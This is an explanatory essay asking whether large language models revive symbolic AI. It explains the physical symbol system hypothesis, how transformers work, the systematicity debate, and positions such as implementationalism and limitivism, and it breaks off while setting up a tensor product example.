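# Are large language models a revival of symbolic AI?

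## Symbolic AI, neural networks and what the question asks

Symbolic AI is the tradition in artificial intelligence that builds intelligent behaviour out of explicit symbols, structures made of those symbols, and rules that act on the structures. It was an early front-runner, but neural networks, which learn from examples by adjusting large numbers of connection strengths, overtook it in the early 2010s. Neural networks now underlie the large language models (LLMs) behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. These models write computer code, prove theorems and follow abstract patterns, which many researchers once thought required a symbol-manipulating program. Whether their success is a revival of symbolic AI depends on what symbolic AI originally claimed and on which part of a modern system one is asking about.

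### The physical symbol system hypothesis

The classic statement of the claim comes from Allen Newell and Herbert Simon's 1975 Turing Award lecture, *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*. They define a physical symbol system as a machine that holds symbols and works on them. Symbols are physical patterns that can be related to one another to form larger structures called expressions. The machine has processes that create, modify, copy and destroy expressions. "Physical" means that engineers could build such a system out of ordinary parts.

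An expression *designates* an object if, given the expression, the system can affect the object or behave in ways that depend on it. The system *interprets* an expression if the expression designates a process and the system can carry that process out, as a computer does when it runs a stored program. Newell and Simon also require that any symbol can stand for anything, that an expression stays the same until a process changes it, and that the system has room for an essentially unbounded number of expressions. An ordinary general-purpose computer comes close to meeting these requirements.

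A toy program for family relations has most of these parts. Suppose it stores two facts and one rule:

- parent(Ann, Ben)
- parent(Ben, Cleo)
- if parent(X, Y) and parent(Y, Z), then grandparent(X, Z)

"Ann", "Ben", "Cleo" and "parent" are symbols, and each line is an expression. X, Y and Z are variables, which can stand for any name. The program applies the rule by matching the rule's first condition against the first fact, which sets X to Ann and Y to Ben. The second condition is now parent(Ben, Z). The program searches its facts, finds parent(Ben, Cleo), sets Z to Cleo, and writes a new expression, grandparent(Ann, Cleo).

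The procedure doesn't depend on who Ann is. If "K7" replaces "Ann" throughout, the same steps yield grandparent(K7, Cleo). But the order of the names matters. If the first fact is changed to parent(Ben, Ann), the program derives nothing, even though the fact contains the same words. The rule also works for any number of objects. d'Avila Garcez (2025), in *Neurosymbolic AI*, makes this point with the transitivity of "greater than": if A is greater than B and B is greater than C, then A is greater than C. Once a system has this rule in logical form, it can reason correctly even about objects that nobody had in mind when the rule was written.

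The drawback is that somebody has to supply the rules. Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?*, a November 2025 feature, describes the most ambitious attempt to do so, a project called Cyc that the computer scientist Doug Lenat started in 1984. From entries such as "people love their children" and "seeing someone you love makes you smile", Cyc's inference program can derive that seeing your child would make you smile. Cyc now has more than 25 million such entries. But not all people love their children, and everyday knowledge is full of similar exceptions, which the approach has always struggled to handle.

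Newell and Simon's hypothesis is that physical symbol systems have "the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". By "sufficient" they meant that any such system, if large enough, could be organized to show general intelligence. By "necessary" they meant that any system showing general intelligence would prove, on analysis, to be a physical symbol system. They offered this as an empirical claim that could turn out false. Language models challenge the "necessary" half, because it is a prediction about what investigators will find inside any generally intelligent machine, whether or not its builders meant to build a symbol system.

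### What a neural network stores

A neural network consists of simple units joined by weighted links. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (Griffiths, Lake and colleagues, 2025) explains that each unit's activation depends on the sum of the activations feeding into it, each multiplied by the weight on its link. A learning algorithm, usually backpropagation, compares the network's output with the desired output and adjusts the weights to reduce the difference. After many examples, the network has "learned" only a set of weights.

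A network trained on family trees might well give Ann as Cleo's grandparent, but it contains no explicit rule for grandparent(X, Z). The answer comes from many weights, most of which also contribute to other answers. Connectionism is the view that cognition in general arises this way, from learned weights in networks of simple units, without built-in symbols or rules.

In *The computational and the representational language of thought hypotheses*, the philosopher David Chalmers contrasts symbolic programs with most neural networks. A symbolic program operates on the same items that carry meaning. For example, "Ben" stands for a person, and the program matches and copies "Ben". Most neural networks operate on individual units, while meaning belongs to patterns across many units. Chalmers calls this subsymbolic computation.

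Such a pattern is a vector, or list of numbers. A network's representation of an input is the vector it holds for that input at some stage of processing. Vectors have an obvious difficulty with structure, which McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) illustrate with made-up two-number vectors in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*. If "dogs" is [2.0, −0.3] and "jump" is [0.6, 1.8], one could represent "dogs jump" by adding them, which gives [2.6, 1.5]. But then "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" would have the same vector, because addition ignores order. Cognitive scientists call the problem of tying each item to its position the binding problem. The family program doesn't have this problem, because the slots between the brackets mark each item's position.

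### A transformer from input to output

Nearly all large language models are transformers, a network design from 2017. Most readers would complete the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary".

Software first cuts the text into tokens, each a word, part of a word or character from a fixed vocabulary. The model then looks up a vector for each token, typically hundreds or thousands of numbers long. From this point until the output, the text exists in the model only as a running vector at each position, which researchers call the residual stream. The stream passes through a stack of layers, each of which computes something from it and adds the result back in. Information from an early layer therefore remains available to later ones unless a later addition cancels it.

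Each layer has two sorts of component. One is a small conventional network that processes every position separately. The other is a set of attention heads, and these are the only parts that move information from one position to another. At position *i*, a head computes a query vector *q* from the residual stream. For that position and every earlier one, it also computes a key vector *k* and a value vector *v*. Multiplying the query with each key gives a score, and the head turns the scores into weights that add up to one. Leaving out a scaling constant, the weight on position *j* and the resulting output are

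$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{q_i \cdot k_j}}{\sum_{m \le i} e^{q_i \cdot k_m}}, \qquad \text{output}_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, v_j$$

If one score is far above the rest, its weight is close to one and the head effectively copies from a single position. If the scores are similar, the head blends many positions. The output is then multiplied by another set of learned weights and added to the residual stream.

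After the final layer, the model converts the vector at the last position into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Software picks a token, appends it to the text, and runs the computation again. Developers first train the model to predict the next token across trillions of tokens of text, then train it further to follow instructions and to work through problems step by step in writing.

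None of this looks much like the family program, but the trained result can contain something rather like a procedure. *LLMs as a synthesis between symbolic and continuous approaches to language* (Boleda, 2025) describes what Wang and colleagues found in 2023 when they traced how GPT-2 small, an early language model, completes sentences like the one about Mary and John. Some heads detect that "John" occurs twice. Others use that information to suppress attention to "John". A third group attends to the names and copies one into the output, which is "Mary" because "John" is suppressed. In effect, the model collects the names, drops the repeated one and outputs what is left, though no programmer wrote that procedure. However, Griffiths and colleagues note that this circuit breaks under small changes of syntax. The family program's rule would not, as long as the facts kept their form.

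### Why tokens do not settle it

Language models read and write symbols, but it is a shortcut to conclude from this alone that they process symbols. *Rate-Coding Bundle Memory* (2026), which proposes a model of symbolic computation in the brain, comes close to this argument. It argues that because language consists of discrete tokens in compositional structures, any model that processes language correctly must by definition be able to perform symbolic operations of some kind.

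The inference holds only if "symbolic operation" means any operation that takes the right strings to the right strings. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* (Goodale and Mascarenhas, 2026) gives a small counterexample using a language with exactly four sentences: aRa, aRb, bRa and bRb. The simplest way to handle this language is to list all four. The list makes no mistakes, but it never analyses a sentence into two terms and a relation, so only its inputs and outputs are symbols.

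A language model cannot be a plain list of sentences. Griffiths and colleagues cite a finding that about 67% of the sentences GPT-2 generated had syntactic structures that no sentence in its training data shared. But there are many possible mechanisms between a list of sentences and a rule with variables, and many of them could produce correct text. d'Avila Garcez says that having symbols as input and output does not make an LLM neurosymbolic, let alone symbolic. Similarly, *Physical symbol systems* (1980) treats the idea that the technical notion of a symbol covers everyday symbols as a hypothesis open to question. So although a printed word is a symbol in the everyday sense, we have to examine a transformer to find out whether anything inside it is a symbol in Newell and Simon's sense.

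Part of the disagreement is about levels of description. The vision scientist David Marr distinguished three. The computational level specifies what problem a system solves and what the ideal solution is. The algorithmic level specifies the representations and steps that reach or approximate that solution. The implementation level covers the physical machinery. The definition of "grandparent" belongs to the computational level, and the family program and a trained network could both satisfy it with quite different algorithms. *Rate-Coding Bundle Memory* is well supported at the computational level, but the four-sentence list shows why that does not settle what happens at the algorithmic level.

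One system can also have two true descriptions at different levels. *Not-So-Strange Love* (McCoy, 2026) describes a network that McCoy and colleagues trained to favour the syllable patterns permitted by a particular linguistic theory. The theory divides languages sharply into possible and impossible. The network could learn the "impossible" ones too, but needed far more data. McCoy suggests that one can call the system discrete at the computational level and graded at the algorithmic level without contradiction.

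### Three questions in one word

"Revival" runs together at least three questions, and people who seem to disagree are often answering different ones.

**Does the model compute with symbols internally?** This question concerns the algorithmic level, meaning how the model's vectors and attention heads turn input tokens into output tokens. The established positions are that networks make symbols unnecessary in a theory of cognition (eliminativism), that they can match symbolic abilities only by implementing a symbol system (implementationalism), and that they implement one approximately (limitivism). Evidence has to come largely from examining the network's internals, because different internal processes could produce the same text.

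**Is a model joined to external programs a symbolic system?** Many deployed models can run code, query databases or submit proofs to a checker. Neurosymbolic AI combines neural networks with explicit symbolic parts like these, though the term is loosely defined. d'Avila Garcez defines the field around a cycle in which researchers put symbolic knowledge into a network, train it, and then extract symbolic descriptions from it, but he also includes hybrids where the two parts work side by side. In *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, Belle and Marcus (2026) use the term for a family of frameworks that includes a language model using a code interpreter. They concede in a footnote that it is debatable whether a Python interpreter counts in the same way as a SAT solver, a program that determines whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a logical formula.

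On either definition, the combined system can be partly symbolic while the network inside it is no better understood than before. If a model writes a program and an interpreter runs it, the interpreter gives the program's variables their values. That is good engineering and may vindicate symbolic tools, but it is not evidence about what happens in the network's residual stream.

**Does the success of language models vindicate the symbolic theory of mind?** This question is about people. The 2026 essay *Symbols, neural networks, and mathematical intelligence* answers no, even for models that use formal tools to do mathematics. It argues that mathematicians also write equations and use algebra software, and that this does not make the intelligence guiding their work a classical symbol system. The essay says that people, much like neural networks, learn formal symbol manipulation with effort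 and still make mistakes at it.

Griffiths and colleagues reach a more mixed conclusion. Humans' ability to combine ideas, produce novelty and learn quickly used to count as evidence that the mind works by manipulating symbols. Neural networks now do similar things, so these behaviours no longer support symbols at the algorithmic level. But these networks learned from language, code and mathematics, which Griffiths and colleagues class as products of symbolic systems, so symbols are still useful for describing the problem that minds and models are solving. This does little to weaken the case for symbols in the mind. *The Best Game in Town*, by Quilty-Dunn, Porot and Mandelbaum, bases that case mostly on experiments on perception, on infants and animals, and on fast intuitive judgement in adults, and language models do not invalidate those results.

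Language models and human minds could differ in whether they use symbols. If researchers showed that a generally intelligent model contained nothing resembling a symbol system, the "necessary" half of Newell and Simon's hypothesis would be false, even if human thought were entirely symbolic. If they instead found symbols in every model they examined, that would fit the hypothesis but leave open whether brains, which learn from far less text, also use symbols.

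### What would count as a symbol

Progress on the internal question requires tests that a network could fail. Most of the usual tests appear in some form in Quilty-Dunn and colleagues' list of the marks of a language of thought, the sentence-like medium of thinking that the philosopher Jerry Fodor proposed in 1975.

Start with discreteness. A symbol is a separate unit, and one can remove it without disturbing its neighbours. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues compare the phrase "pink square object" with a picture of a pink square. Delete "square" from the phrase and "pink" survives. In the picture, the part that shows the colour is the part that shows the shape. Since a network's activations are continuous, discreteness there will be a matter of degree, but the degree can be high. Boleda's example is the sigmoid, a function that many networks have used to limit a unit's output:

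$$\sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}$$

An input of 0.5 gives about 0.62, an intermediate value, whereas an input of 10 gives 0.99995, which is effectively 1. Training determines whether a unit produces graded outputs or outputs that are nearly always 0 or 1.

Roles must also be independent of their fillers. In "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John", the role of lover is the same whoever occupies it, and John is the same item in either position. A network could instead use unrelated patterns for John-as-lover and John-as-loved and still get both sentences right. But with 50,000 words and ten roles, it would need 500,000 patterns to cover every pairing, while a system that keeps words and roles apart needs 50,010 and a method of combining them. McCoy and colleagues consider separate patterns for every pairing unlikely in LLMs, partly for this reason.

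Variable binding requires a more temporary link. When the family program set X to Ann, it created a link that it could look up a step later and then discard. The value could have been any name, including one invented a moment ago. If a model tracks "Ann" well because the name is common in its training data, that is not evidence that it can form such temporary links with arbitrary names.

A complex representation has compositional structure if it contains its parts and its content depends on those parts and their arrangement. Goodale and Mascarenhas write "Ann introduced Bill to Claire" as I(a, b, c). A system that holds this formula also holds symbols for the relation and the three people, so by default it can also form I(b, a, c), "Bill introduced Ann to Claire". Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn based their 1988 argument against connectionism, the argument from systematicity, on this kind of guarantee.

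The remaining test is whether the system's operations are sensitive only to the structure of its representations. For example, replacing a with a variable in I(a, b, c) lets one infer that someone introduced Bill to Claire, and the step is valid whoever a, b and c are. Likewise, "A or B" and "not A" together imply B, whatever A and B are about. This is probably the hardest test, and passing the others does not guarantee passing it. Chalmers thinks it is arguable that current language models have structured representations of facts but that their computation is still subsymbolic. If so, they could perform operations that respect symbolic structure, but these would be only a tiny subset of what they can do with a vector.

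Researchers disagree about how much weight a pass deserves. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues treat their six properties as somewhat independent scales rather than strict requirements, and expect them to occur together where there is a language of thought. *Neural Hardware for the Language of Thought* (2025) objects that four of the six, including discrete constituents and role-filler independence, also occur in formats that are not language-like. For example, patterns of neural activity often cluster into discrete categories. If this is right, finding discreteness alone in a language model is weak evidence of symbols, and finding several of the properties together in the same representations would be considerably stronger evidence.

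Researchers also disagree over what counts as a pass. One way to solve the binding problem, called a tensor product representation, is to multiply the vector for each filler with the vector for its role and add up the results. McCoy and colleagues regard the resulting vector as symbolic structure in another form, because a linear calculation can recover which filler occupies which role, and the recovery is exact if the role vectors are linearly independent. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues hold that the scheme only simulates compositionality, since the original elements do not keep their identity inside the product. The two groups could therefore disagree about whether a network contains symbols even if they agreed on the value of every number in it.

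## Arguments about what would count as symbol processing

The dispute over tensor products is part of a longer argument that Fodor and Pylyshyn began in 1988. The neural networks of that time were tiny by today's standards, but people who disagree about symbols in language models still largely use Fodor and Pylyshyn's terms.

### The systematicity argument

Fodor and Pylyshyn, in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, start from the observation that a native English speaker who knows how to say that John loves the girl also knows how to say that the girl loves John. Someone who learns English from a phrase book could memorize "Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat" without knowing how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. The native speaker's ability is systematic, meaning that the capacity to understand one sentence comes with the capacity to understand related sentences.

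An older argument for symbols relied on productivity, the ability to understand an unlimited number of sentences. It needs an idealization, since nobody ever understands more than a finite number, and connectionists refused to grant it. Systematicity assumes less, because it shows up in short, everyday sentences. The argument then runs as follows:

1. People's command of language is systematic.
2. Understanding a sentence involves having the thought that it expresses. So thought is systematic too, and whoever can think that John loves the girl can think that the girl loves John.
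3. The only available explanation is that the two thoughts consist of the same parts in different arrangements, and that each part means the same in both.
4. Representations in a connectionist network have no such parts. A network with a node for "John loves the girl" may or may not have one for "the girl loves John".
5. So the mind, at the level of thought, is not a connectionist network.

Fodor and Pylyshyn support the first step with arguments about animals and inference as well as language. If animals lacked systematic minds, we would expect some to be able to learn to choose the picture where the square is larger than the triangle, but never the one where the triangle is larger than the square. They bet that such animals are rare. For inference, they argue that a designer can wire a network to conclude P from both "P and Q and R" and "P and Q", but could just as easily wire it to draw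 only one of these inferences. They claim that human reasoning does not have such gaps.

An obvious objection to step 4 is that a connectionist can build a network with both nodes. Fodor and Pylyshyn agree, but reply that this only shows that networks can be systematic and doesn't explain why they would be. To explain that, they argue, a connectionist has to specify a mechanism that *ensures* that every network with one node has the other. In 1988, the only such mechanism they knew of was a symbol system.

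This is a demanding standard, and today's language models meet it only in part. Griffiths and colleagues report that new architectures alone do not solve the problem, since networks trained on perfectly systematic data can still fail to generalize systematically. They find better results with large language models and with meta-learning, which trains a network on a long series of small learning problems that each require it to combine familiar parts in new ways. So if anything ensures systematicity in these models, it is the training together with the architecture. Whether that counts as an explanation depends on what the training produces inside the network, which might be a symbol system.

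### The dilemma

McLaughlin (2009), in *Systematicity redux*, presents the challenge to connectionism as a dilemma. If connectionism cannot explain systematicity, it is not an adequate theory of the mind's architecture, but if it explains systematicity by implementing a language of thought, it is not an alternative to the language of thought.

"Implementing" is used here as it is for computers, whose circuits implement their programs. Fodor and Pylyshyn's example is the VAX, a computer of the period. Electrically, a VAX is a network of elements that pass excitation to one another and switch at a threshold, but its programs don't work by spreading excitation among ideas. A brain or an artificial network could likewise consist of neuron-like units and still run a symbol system. Psychology could then mostly ignore the units, as a geologist describing rivers can mostly ignore molecules.

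Connectionists have more options than the dilemma suggests, and Fodor and Pylyshyn themselves list four. Connectionists could insist on unstructured representations, accept that their networks implement a symbolic system, claim to explain only part of the mind, such as statistical inference, or accept structured representations but deny that the processes working on them are symbolic. Fodor and Pylyshyn dismiss the last option, arguing that association between ideas is not sensitive to their structure. They compare someone who takes it to a person with "the can but not the opener". They also said that nobody had a serious proposal for putting constituent structure into a network.

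Both points are now dated. Tensor product representations are such a proposal, and a transformer's attention heads do much more than associate items that occurred together. Chalmers's suggestion that language models have structured representations but compute subsymbolically is a version of the option that Fodor and Pylyshyn dismissed. They could still reply that any process sensitive to structure is symbolic, but that would make the second half of the dilemma true by definition, and it would give no information about how a particular network works.

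### Three connectionist replies

One reply is that people are less systematic than Fodor and Pylyshyn claimed. According to *Symbols, neural networks, and mathematical intelligence*, adults who have just learned something new may agree with the systematic generalization only 70–90% of the time. Griffiths and colleagues add that world knowledge interferes with judgements of logical validity in both people and language models. For example, many people would accept "all flowers need water; roses need water; so roses are flowers" because the conclusion is true, even though it does not follow from the premises.

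Fodor and Pylyshyn's general answer to such evidence is that errors reflect limits on memory and attention. "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved" is almost impossible to follow, but "this is the dog that chased the cat that ate the rat" is easy, so the difficulty cannot come only from embedding one clause in another. The 70–90% figure also concerns generalizations that people had only just learned, whereas the systematicity argument concerns thoughts whose parts are already familiar. Someone could score 80% on a rule learned ten minutes ago and still always understand "the girl loves John". Still, if people miss 10–30% of systematic generalizations, missing the same share does not show that a network lacks whatever people have.

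A deeper reply is that rules and symbols only approximately describe behaviour that some other process produces. McClelland, Botvinick and colleagues (2010), in *Letting structure emerge*, compare cognition to an anthill. An anthill can rise 7.5 metres and contain an elaborate network of passages, but no ant has a plan of it. Ants carry dirt outside when certain gases build up, and the structure is a by-product. In their view, linguistic rules are likewise an observer's description of the result, sometimes helpful but often misleading.

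Their best evidence is that the supposed units of language can be present to different degrees. "Memory" has more than two syllables but fewer than three. "Softly" has almost no "t" sound, and "swiftly" has rather more. "Prefabricate" gets its meaning from its parts, "corner" has nothing to do with corn, and "predict" is somewhere in between. Experiments show that people's responses to such words are graded in a corresponding way. In a symbolic theory, "pre-" either is or isn't a unit in "predict", whereas a network can give it whatever degree of independence the data support.

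But these examples come mostly from sounds and word formation, which the systematicity argument doesn't cover. Fodor and Pylyshyn say explicitly that systematicity belongs to syntax, and that learning vocabulary really is like learning a phrase book. McClelland and colleagues also mention borderline grammatical sentences, but these don't show that someone could understand "John loves the girl" without understanding "The girl loves John." Both sides may be right about their own examples.

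The remaining reply concerns formal reasoning, which looks like the clearest case of symbol processing in people. The 1986 *Parallel Distributed Processing* volumes, the founding texts of modern connectionism, propose that people do it largely outside their heads. Few people can look at 343 × 822 and see the answer, but anyone who has learned long multiplication can write one number under the other and see that the first step is to put a 6 below the 3 and the 2. Writing the 6 makes the next step easy to see. Each step consists of recognizing a pattern, and the symbols are on the paper. With practice, people learn to do simple problems mentally by imagining the paper.

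This is a plausible account of long multiplication, and it resembles the way language models now write out their reasoning. But it doesn't fully answer the systematicity argument. People understand who loves whom without writing anything down, and if Fodor and Pylyshyn are right about animals, creatures with no external symbols also think systematically.

### Eliminativism, implementationalism and limitivism

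The argument and its replies give more substance to the three established positions on how neural networks relate to symbols.

**Eliminativism**, as Marcus explains in *Rethinking Eliminative Connectionism* (1998), would replace symbol manipulation in theories of cognition with descriptions of networks of interconnected nodes. In Fodor and Pylyshyn's paper, an "Eliminativist" is instead someone who denies that the mind has representations of any kind. Connectionists are not Eliminativists in this second sense, since they routinely say what their networks' units represent.

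**Implementationalism** is Fodor and Pylyshyn's view that a network can match symbolic abilities only by implementing a symbol system. The network need not contain written rules. They point out that a classical machine can have its whole program wired in, and that only the data it works on must have explicit symbolic structure. Failing to find a stored rule of grammar in a language model therefore doesn't refute their view. The relevant evidence would be whether the model has structured representations of particular sentences.

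**Limitivism**, the position of the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky, is that networks approach symbol systems in the limit but realize them only approximately. Newton's mechanics similarly approximates Einstein's. Its error for the momentum of an airliner is less than one part in a trillion, but its error near the speed of light is large. Smolensky illustrates his position with an example that Fodor and Pylyshyn quote. Subtracting a network's representation of "can without coffee" from its representation of "can with coffee" leaves a representation of coffee. Doing the same with "man without coffee" and "man with coffee" leaves a somewhat different one. On this view, "coffee" names a family of similar vectors rather than a single item that recurs exactly.

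Fodor and Pylyshyn object that similarity between relations is not enough for logical inference. For example, turtles are slower than rabbits, and rabbits are slower than Ferraris, so turtles are slower than Ferraris. This inference is valid because "slower than" is the same relation throughout. If the relation were only similar each time, they argue, the premises would not guarantee the conclusion.

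Strictly, nothing does, and a limitivist can accept that. The network would usually get the right answer, and it would fail in a predictable way. Suppose that each step of a chain comes out right with probability 0.99 and that errors are independent. The probability of getting through *n* steps is then

$$0.99^{n}$$

which is about 0.90 for ten steps and 0.37 for a hundred. A digital computer avoids this build-up by resetting every voltage to a clean 0 or 1 as it goes.

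This suggests how evidence could distinguish between the positions. Suppose a network reliably answers questions about grandparents, and researchers find the part of its activations that seems to represent Ann as Ben's parent. They then replace that part with the pattern for another name, K7.

If the network implements a symbol system, the edit should change its answer to K7 for any name and leave everything else unchanged. Any remaining errors should be those a symbolic program would make if it ran out of memory or time. If limitivism is right, the edit should work most of the time, and its failures should depend on factors irrelevant to a symbolic program, such as how similar two names' vectors are or how often a name occurred in training. If eliminativism is right, either no such edit exists, or it works only on the examples researchers used to find it.

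Output alone can't show which of the three positions is right, because all three allow a well-trained network to give correct answers. Griffiths and colleagues expect the truth to lie between implementing symbols and eliminating them. They add that researchers need a better philosophical account of when one system implements another. The answer could well differ between tasks, even within a single model.

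### Marcus on variables

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus made the case against eliminativism more testable. He argued that abstraction requires operations over variables, meaning procedures that apply to any value, including values the learner has never encountered.

Marcus (2003) illustrates this with a puzzle. A learner sees pairs of four-digit binary strings in which the output always copies the input, such as 1010 and 1010. Every string in the training examples ends in 0. When asked what output goes with 1111, people say 1111. In effect they have learned *f*(*x*) = *x*, where *x* can be any string. But the examples fit 1110 equally well, because the last digit of the output has always been 0.

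A simple network gives this second answer, and the standard learning rule shows why. Suppose that four input units connect directly to four output units. After each example, the weight from input *j* to output *i* changes by

$$\Delta w_{ij} = \eta\,(t_i - o_i)\,x_j$$

where *η* is a small constant, *t* is the correct output, *o* is the network's output and *x* is the input. The last input digit is 0 in every example, so every weight leading from it changes by zero. Meanwhile the last output unit learns to produce 0 whatever the other digits are. Given 1111, the network therefore outputs 111 followed by something close to 0. What it learned about copying the first three digits is stored in other weights, and does nothing for the fourth.

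Marcus concluded from cases like this that the eliminative networks popular in 1998 could not extend universal relationships beyond their training space. People do this easily. If they are told "if glork then frum" and then "glork", they infer "frum".

Transformers avoid this limitation. A transformer that reads each digit as a separate token applies the same weights at every position, so what it learns about copying one digit can carry over to the next. But Marcus's 1998 paper also suggested that a network could avoid the limitation if its architecture implemented symbol manipulation. Griffiths and colleagues observe that transformers can be seen as doing something like this, since information at one position can direct attention to another, much as a program looks up an address in memory. If so, the success of transformers counts against the networks Marcus criticized but leaves open whether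 he was right that those networks needed symbol manipulation.

### Learned or built in

In 2022 this disagreement reached a wider audience through two essays in the magazine Noema. The philosopher Jacob Browning and Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who was then Meta's chief AI scientist, wrote the first. They describe the central question as whether designers must build symbol manipulation into a system or the system can learn it. They think a system can learn it, and that people learn it too, as a cultural invention for communicating and working together.

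Browning and LeCun admit that the models of 2022 were unreliable. When asked for a beagle in a pink harness chasing a squirrel, the image generator DALL-E sometimes drew a pink beagle or put the harness on the squirrel. They think such failures can be overcome, whereas Marcus, by their account, thinks they can't, because a system that doesn't start with symbol manipulation will never acquire it.

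In a reply in Noema, Marcus rejects that description. Marcus writes that symbol manipulation could of course be learned, as *The Algebraic Mind* had already said, but distinguishes how a system develops from how it computes once it has developed. A neural network that learned to manipulate symbols would still be manipulating them, and Marcus would call it a hybrid.

Marcus is right about this. Learning algorithms produce all of a language model's weights, but that is not evidence either way about whether the result is a symbol system. Fodor and Pylyshyn made a related point in 1988, when they said their classical architecture was neutral on whether knowledge is innate.

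The distinction does not answer all of Browning and LeCun's position. They also write that deep learning aims at the right symbol-using behaviour in the world, not at symbol manipulation inside the machine. That claim is about how the system operates and is close to eliminativism.

On the practical question, Marcus believed that the systems of 2022 had neither built-in symbol manipulation nor a reliable way to acquire it. He cited Minerva, a mathematical language model that struggled to multiply four-digit numbers. That evidence is out of date now that a language model has found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which had been open for almost 90 years. Marcus's other main argument is that infants extend abstract patterns to new examples long before any schooling. This is harder to dismiss, but it concerns how people come to have symbols, and language models receive far more data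 than any infant does.

### Symbols in the problem, not in the process

Griffiths and colleagues propose to resolve the dispute by applying symbolic and subsymbolic accounts at different levels of description. Symbolic systems such as grammar, logic and code describe the abstract problem that minds and models have to solve, which is Marr's computational level. Subsymbolic processes solve that problem approximately, at the algorithmic level. This would explain why behaviour looks rule-governed overall but departs from the rules in detail.

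The proposal is substantive at the computational level, because symbolic theories can help build better learners. McCoy reports that the network trained to favour one theory's syllable patterns could learn such patterns from 100 examples, while standard networks needed 20,000. It would be surprising if a theory that was only a convenient summary saved that much data.

The half of the proposal about algorithms has weaker support. The humanlike behaviour of neural networks undermines the older evidence for symbols in human minds only if the networks don't use symbols, and an implementationalist will say that they do. Griffiths and colleagues acknowledge that the case for symbols at the algorithmic level now needs new kinds of evidence, or a demonstration that networks produce these behaviours *by* implementing symbolic systems. They also cite studies of networks' internals whose results can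 be read as forms of symbol processing. Their argument therefore removes a reason to believe in symbols at the algorithmic level without giving a reason to deny that they exist there.

McClelland and colleagues raise a different difficulty, originally as a criticism of probabilistic models of the mind. Defenders of a computational-level theory can count every fact that fits it as support and leave every fact that doesn't to some future theory of the algorithm. McClelland and colleagues cite an experiment in which people learned which events predicted which others. With plenty of time, people made inferences that matched the ideal solution. When they had to respond very quickly, they seemed to learn by something more like gradually adjusting connections. The abstract problem was the same in both conditions, so a description of the problem could not predict the difference.

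The argument for symbols at the computational level may also be circular, because it rests partly on classing the networks' training data as the product of symbolic systems. This is uncontroversial for code and formal logic, but the two sides dispute it for natural language, as with the syllables of "memory". An experiment would be more informative if it compared networks trained on more and less symbolic data.

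### A synthesis of two traditions

Boleda instead locates symbols inside the network, but only in parts of it. The argument starts from language, which is discrete in some respects and fuzzy in others. "A student" takes only a singular verb, as in "A student is crossing the street", but "a group of students" can take either "is" or "are" because it is singular in form and plural in meaning. No rule determines when to say "fast" and when to say "swift". Boleda argues that neural networks can process information in both ways, and that language models learn to use whichever suits the material. On this view, language models are a synthesis of the symbolic and continuous traditions.

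Boleda expects a mix of near-discrete processing for grammar and more distributed processing for word meaning, whereas a limitivist expects the same approximate symbols throughout.

The argument depends on what "near-discrete" means. Boleda applies the term when a small part of the network is causally involved in handling one piece of linguistic information, in a way that people can interpret. She grants that this definition is fuzzy. She cites neurons, attention heads and circuits that seem to meet it, but also reports contrary evidence. In one analysis, about 90% of the attention heads in GPT-2 small responded to several unrelated properties, and when researchers disabled important heads, others took over part of their work.

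A bigger problem than fuzziness is probably that a network can meet Boleda's criterion without being a symbol system in Fodor and Pylyshyn's sense. The networks they attacked often had one labelled node for each idea, which meets the criterion about as well as anything could. Fodor and Pylyshyn still denied that these were symbol systems, because the nodes had no parts and did not combine. They said it made little difference to their argument whether one unit or many encoded an idea. By their standard, a neuron that switches a verb from past to present would not count as a symbol. A network can also fail Boleda's criterion and still be called symbolic. A tensor product representation can spread every symbol across every unit, but McCoy and colleagues count it as symbolic structure.

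So near-discreteness is neither necessary nor sufficient for symbols in Fodor and Pylyshyn's sense. Boleda's case is stronger where components are reused, because reuse across contexts is much closer to what the systematicity argument requires. She cites findings that some parts of the circuit that completes the sentence about Mary and John also serve a quite different task, and that one circuit handles subject–verb agreement in both English and Spanish.

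### When "symbolic" stops meaning anything

All of these positions face the worry that "symbolic" may apply to everything. Language models run on digital hardware, so a program that manipulates 0s and 1s carries out all their calculations. If that makes them symbolic, weather simulations are symbolic too, and eliminativism was false before anyone trained a network. Whether a network's code makes it a hybrid is a similar question, which Browning and LeCun call "semantics".

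A plain list can also capture any finite behaviour, as it did for the language of four sentences. For a model with 50,000 tokens and inputs of ten tokens, the list would have about 10<sup>47</sup> lines. It would be a correct set of rules over discrete symbols, but it would explain nothing. A formal version of this worry is that if the translation between a network's states and a program's states is flexible enough, almost any network counts as running almost any program.

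The term "subsymbolic" can become just as meaningless. In Fodor and Pylyshyn's example, a VAX computer is a network of threshold elements. By that standard, even a pocket calculator could be said to have subsymbolic processes. They warn that the debate becomes trivial unless each side specifies which level it is discussing. They add that each level is implemented in the one below it, from thoughts to neurons to molecules.

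Their own remedy is to consider only states that represent something. This rules out the 0s and 1s, because a single bit in the middle of a language model's arithmetic does not stand for Ann or for a verb. The giant list would still qualify, because its entries are meaningful sentences. To exclude it, a symbolic description must also be far shorter than the behaviour it covers and make predictions that could fail. If researchers say that a certain vector is the model's symbol for Ann, they should be able to insert it into the model's processing of a sentence they have not yet examined and predict how the model's answer will change.

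## What symbolic computation a transformer can carry out in principle

A network that only adds up word vectors represents "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" identically. This is called the binding problem. McCoy and colleagues point out that it also arises in arithmetic, where 4 − 7 differs from 7 − 4, and in logic, where "if P, then Q" differs from "if Q, then P". Paul Smolensky's tensor product representation, which dates from around 1990, solves the problem exactly.

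### Tensor products in numbers

Give each word and each role a vector:

- cats = (1, 0) and dogs = (0, 1)
- subject = (1, 0) and object = (0, 1)

Words and roles can use the same numbers because they go on different sides of a table. The example leaves out the verb because it is the same in both sentences.

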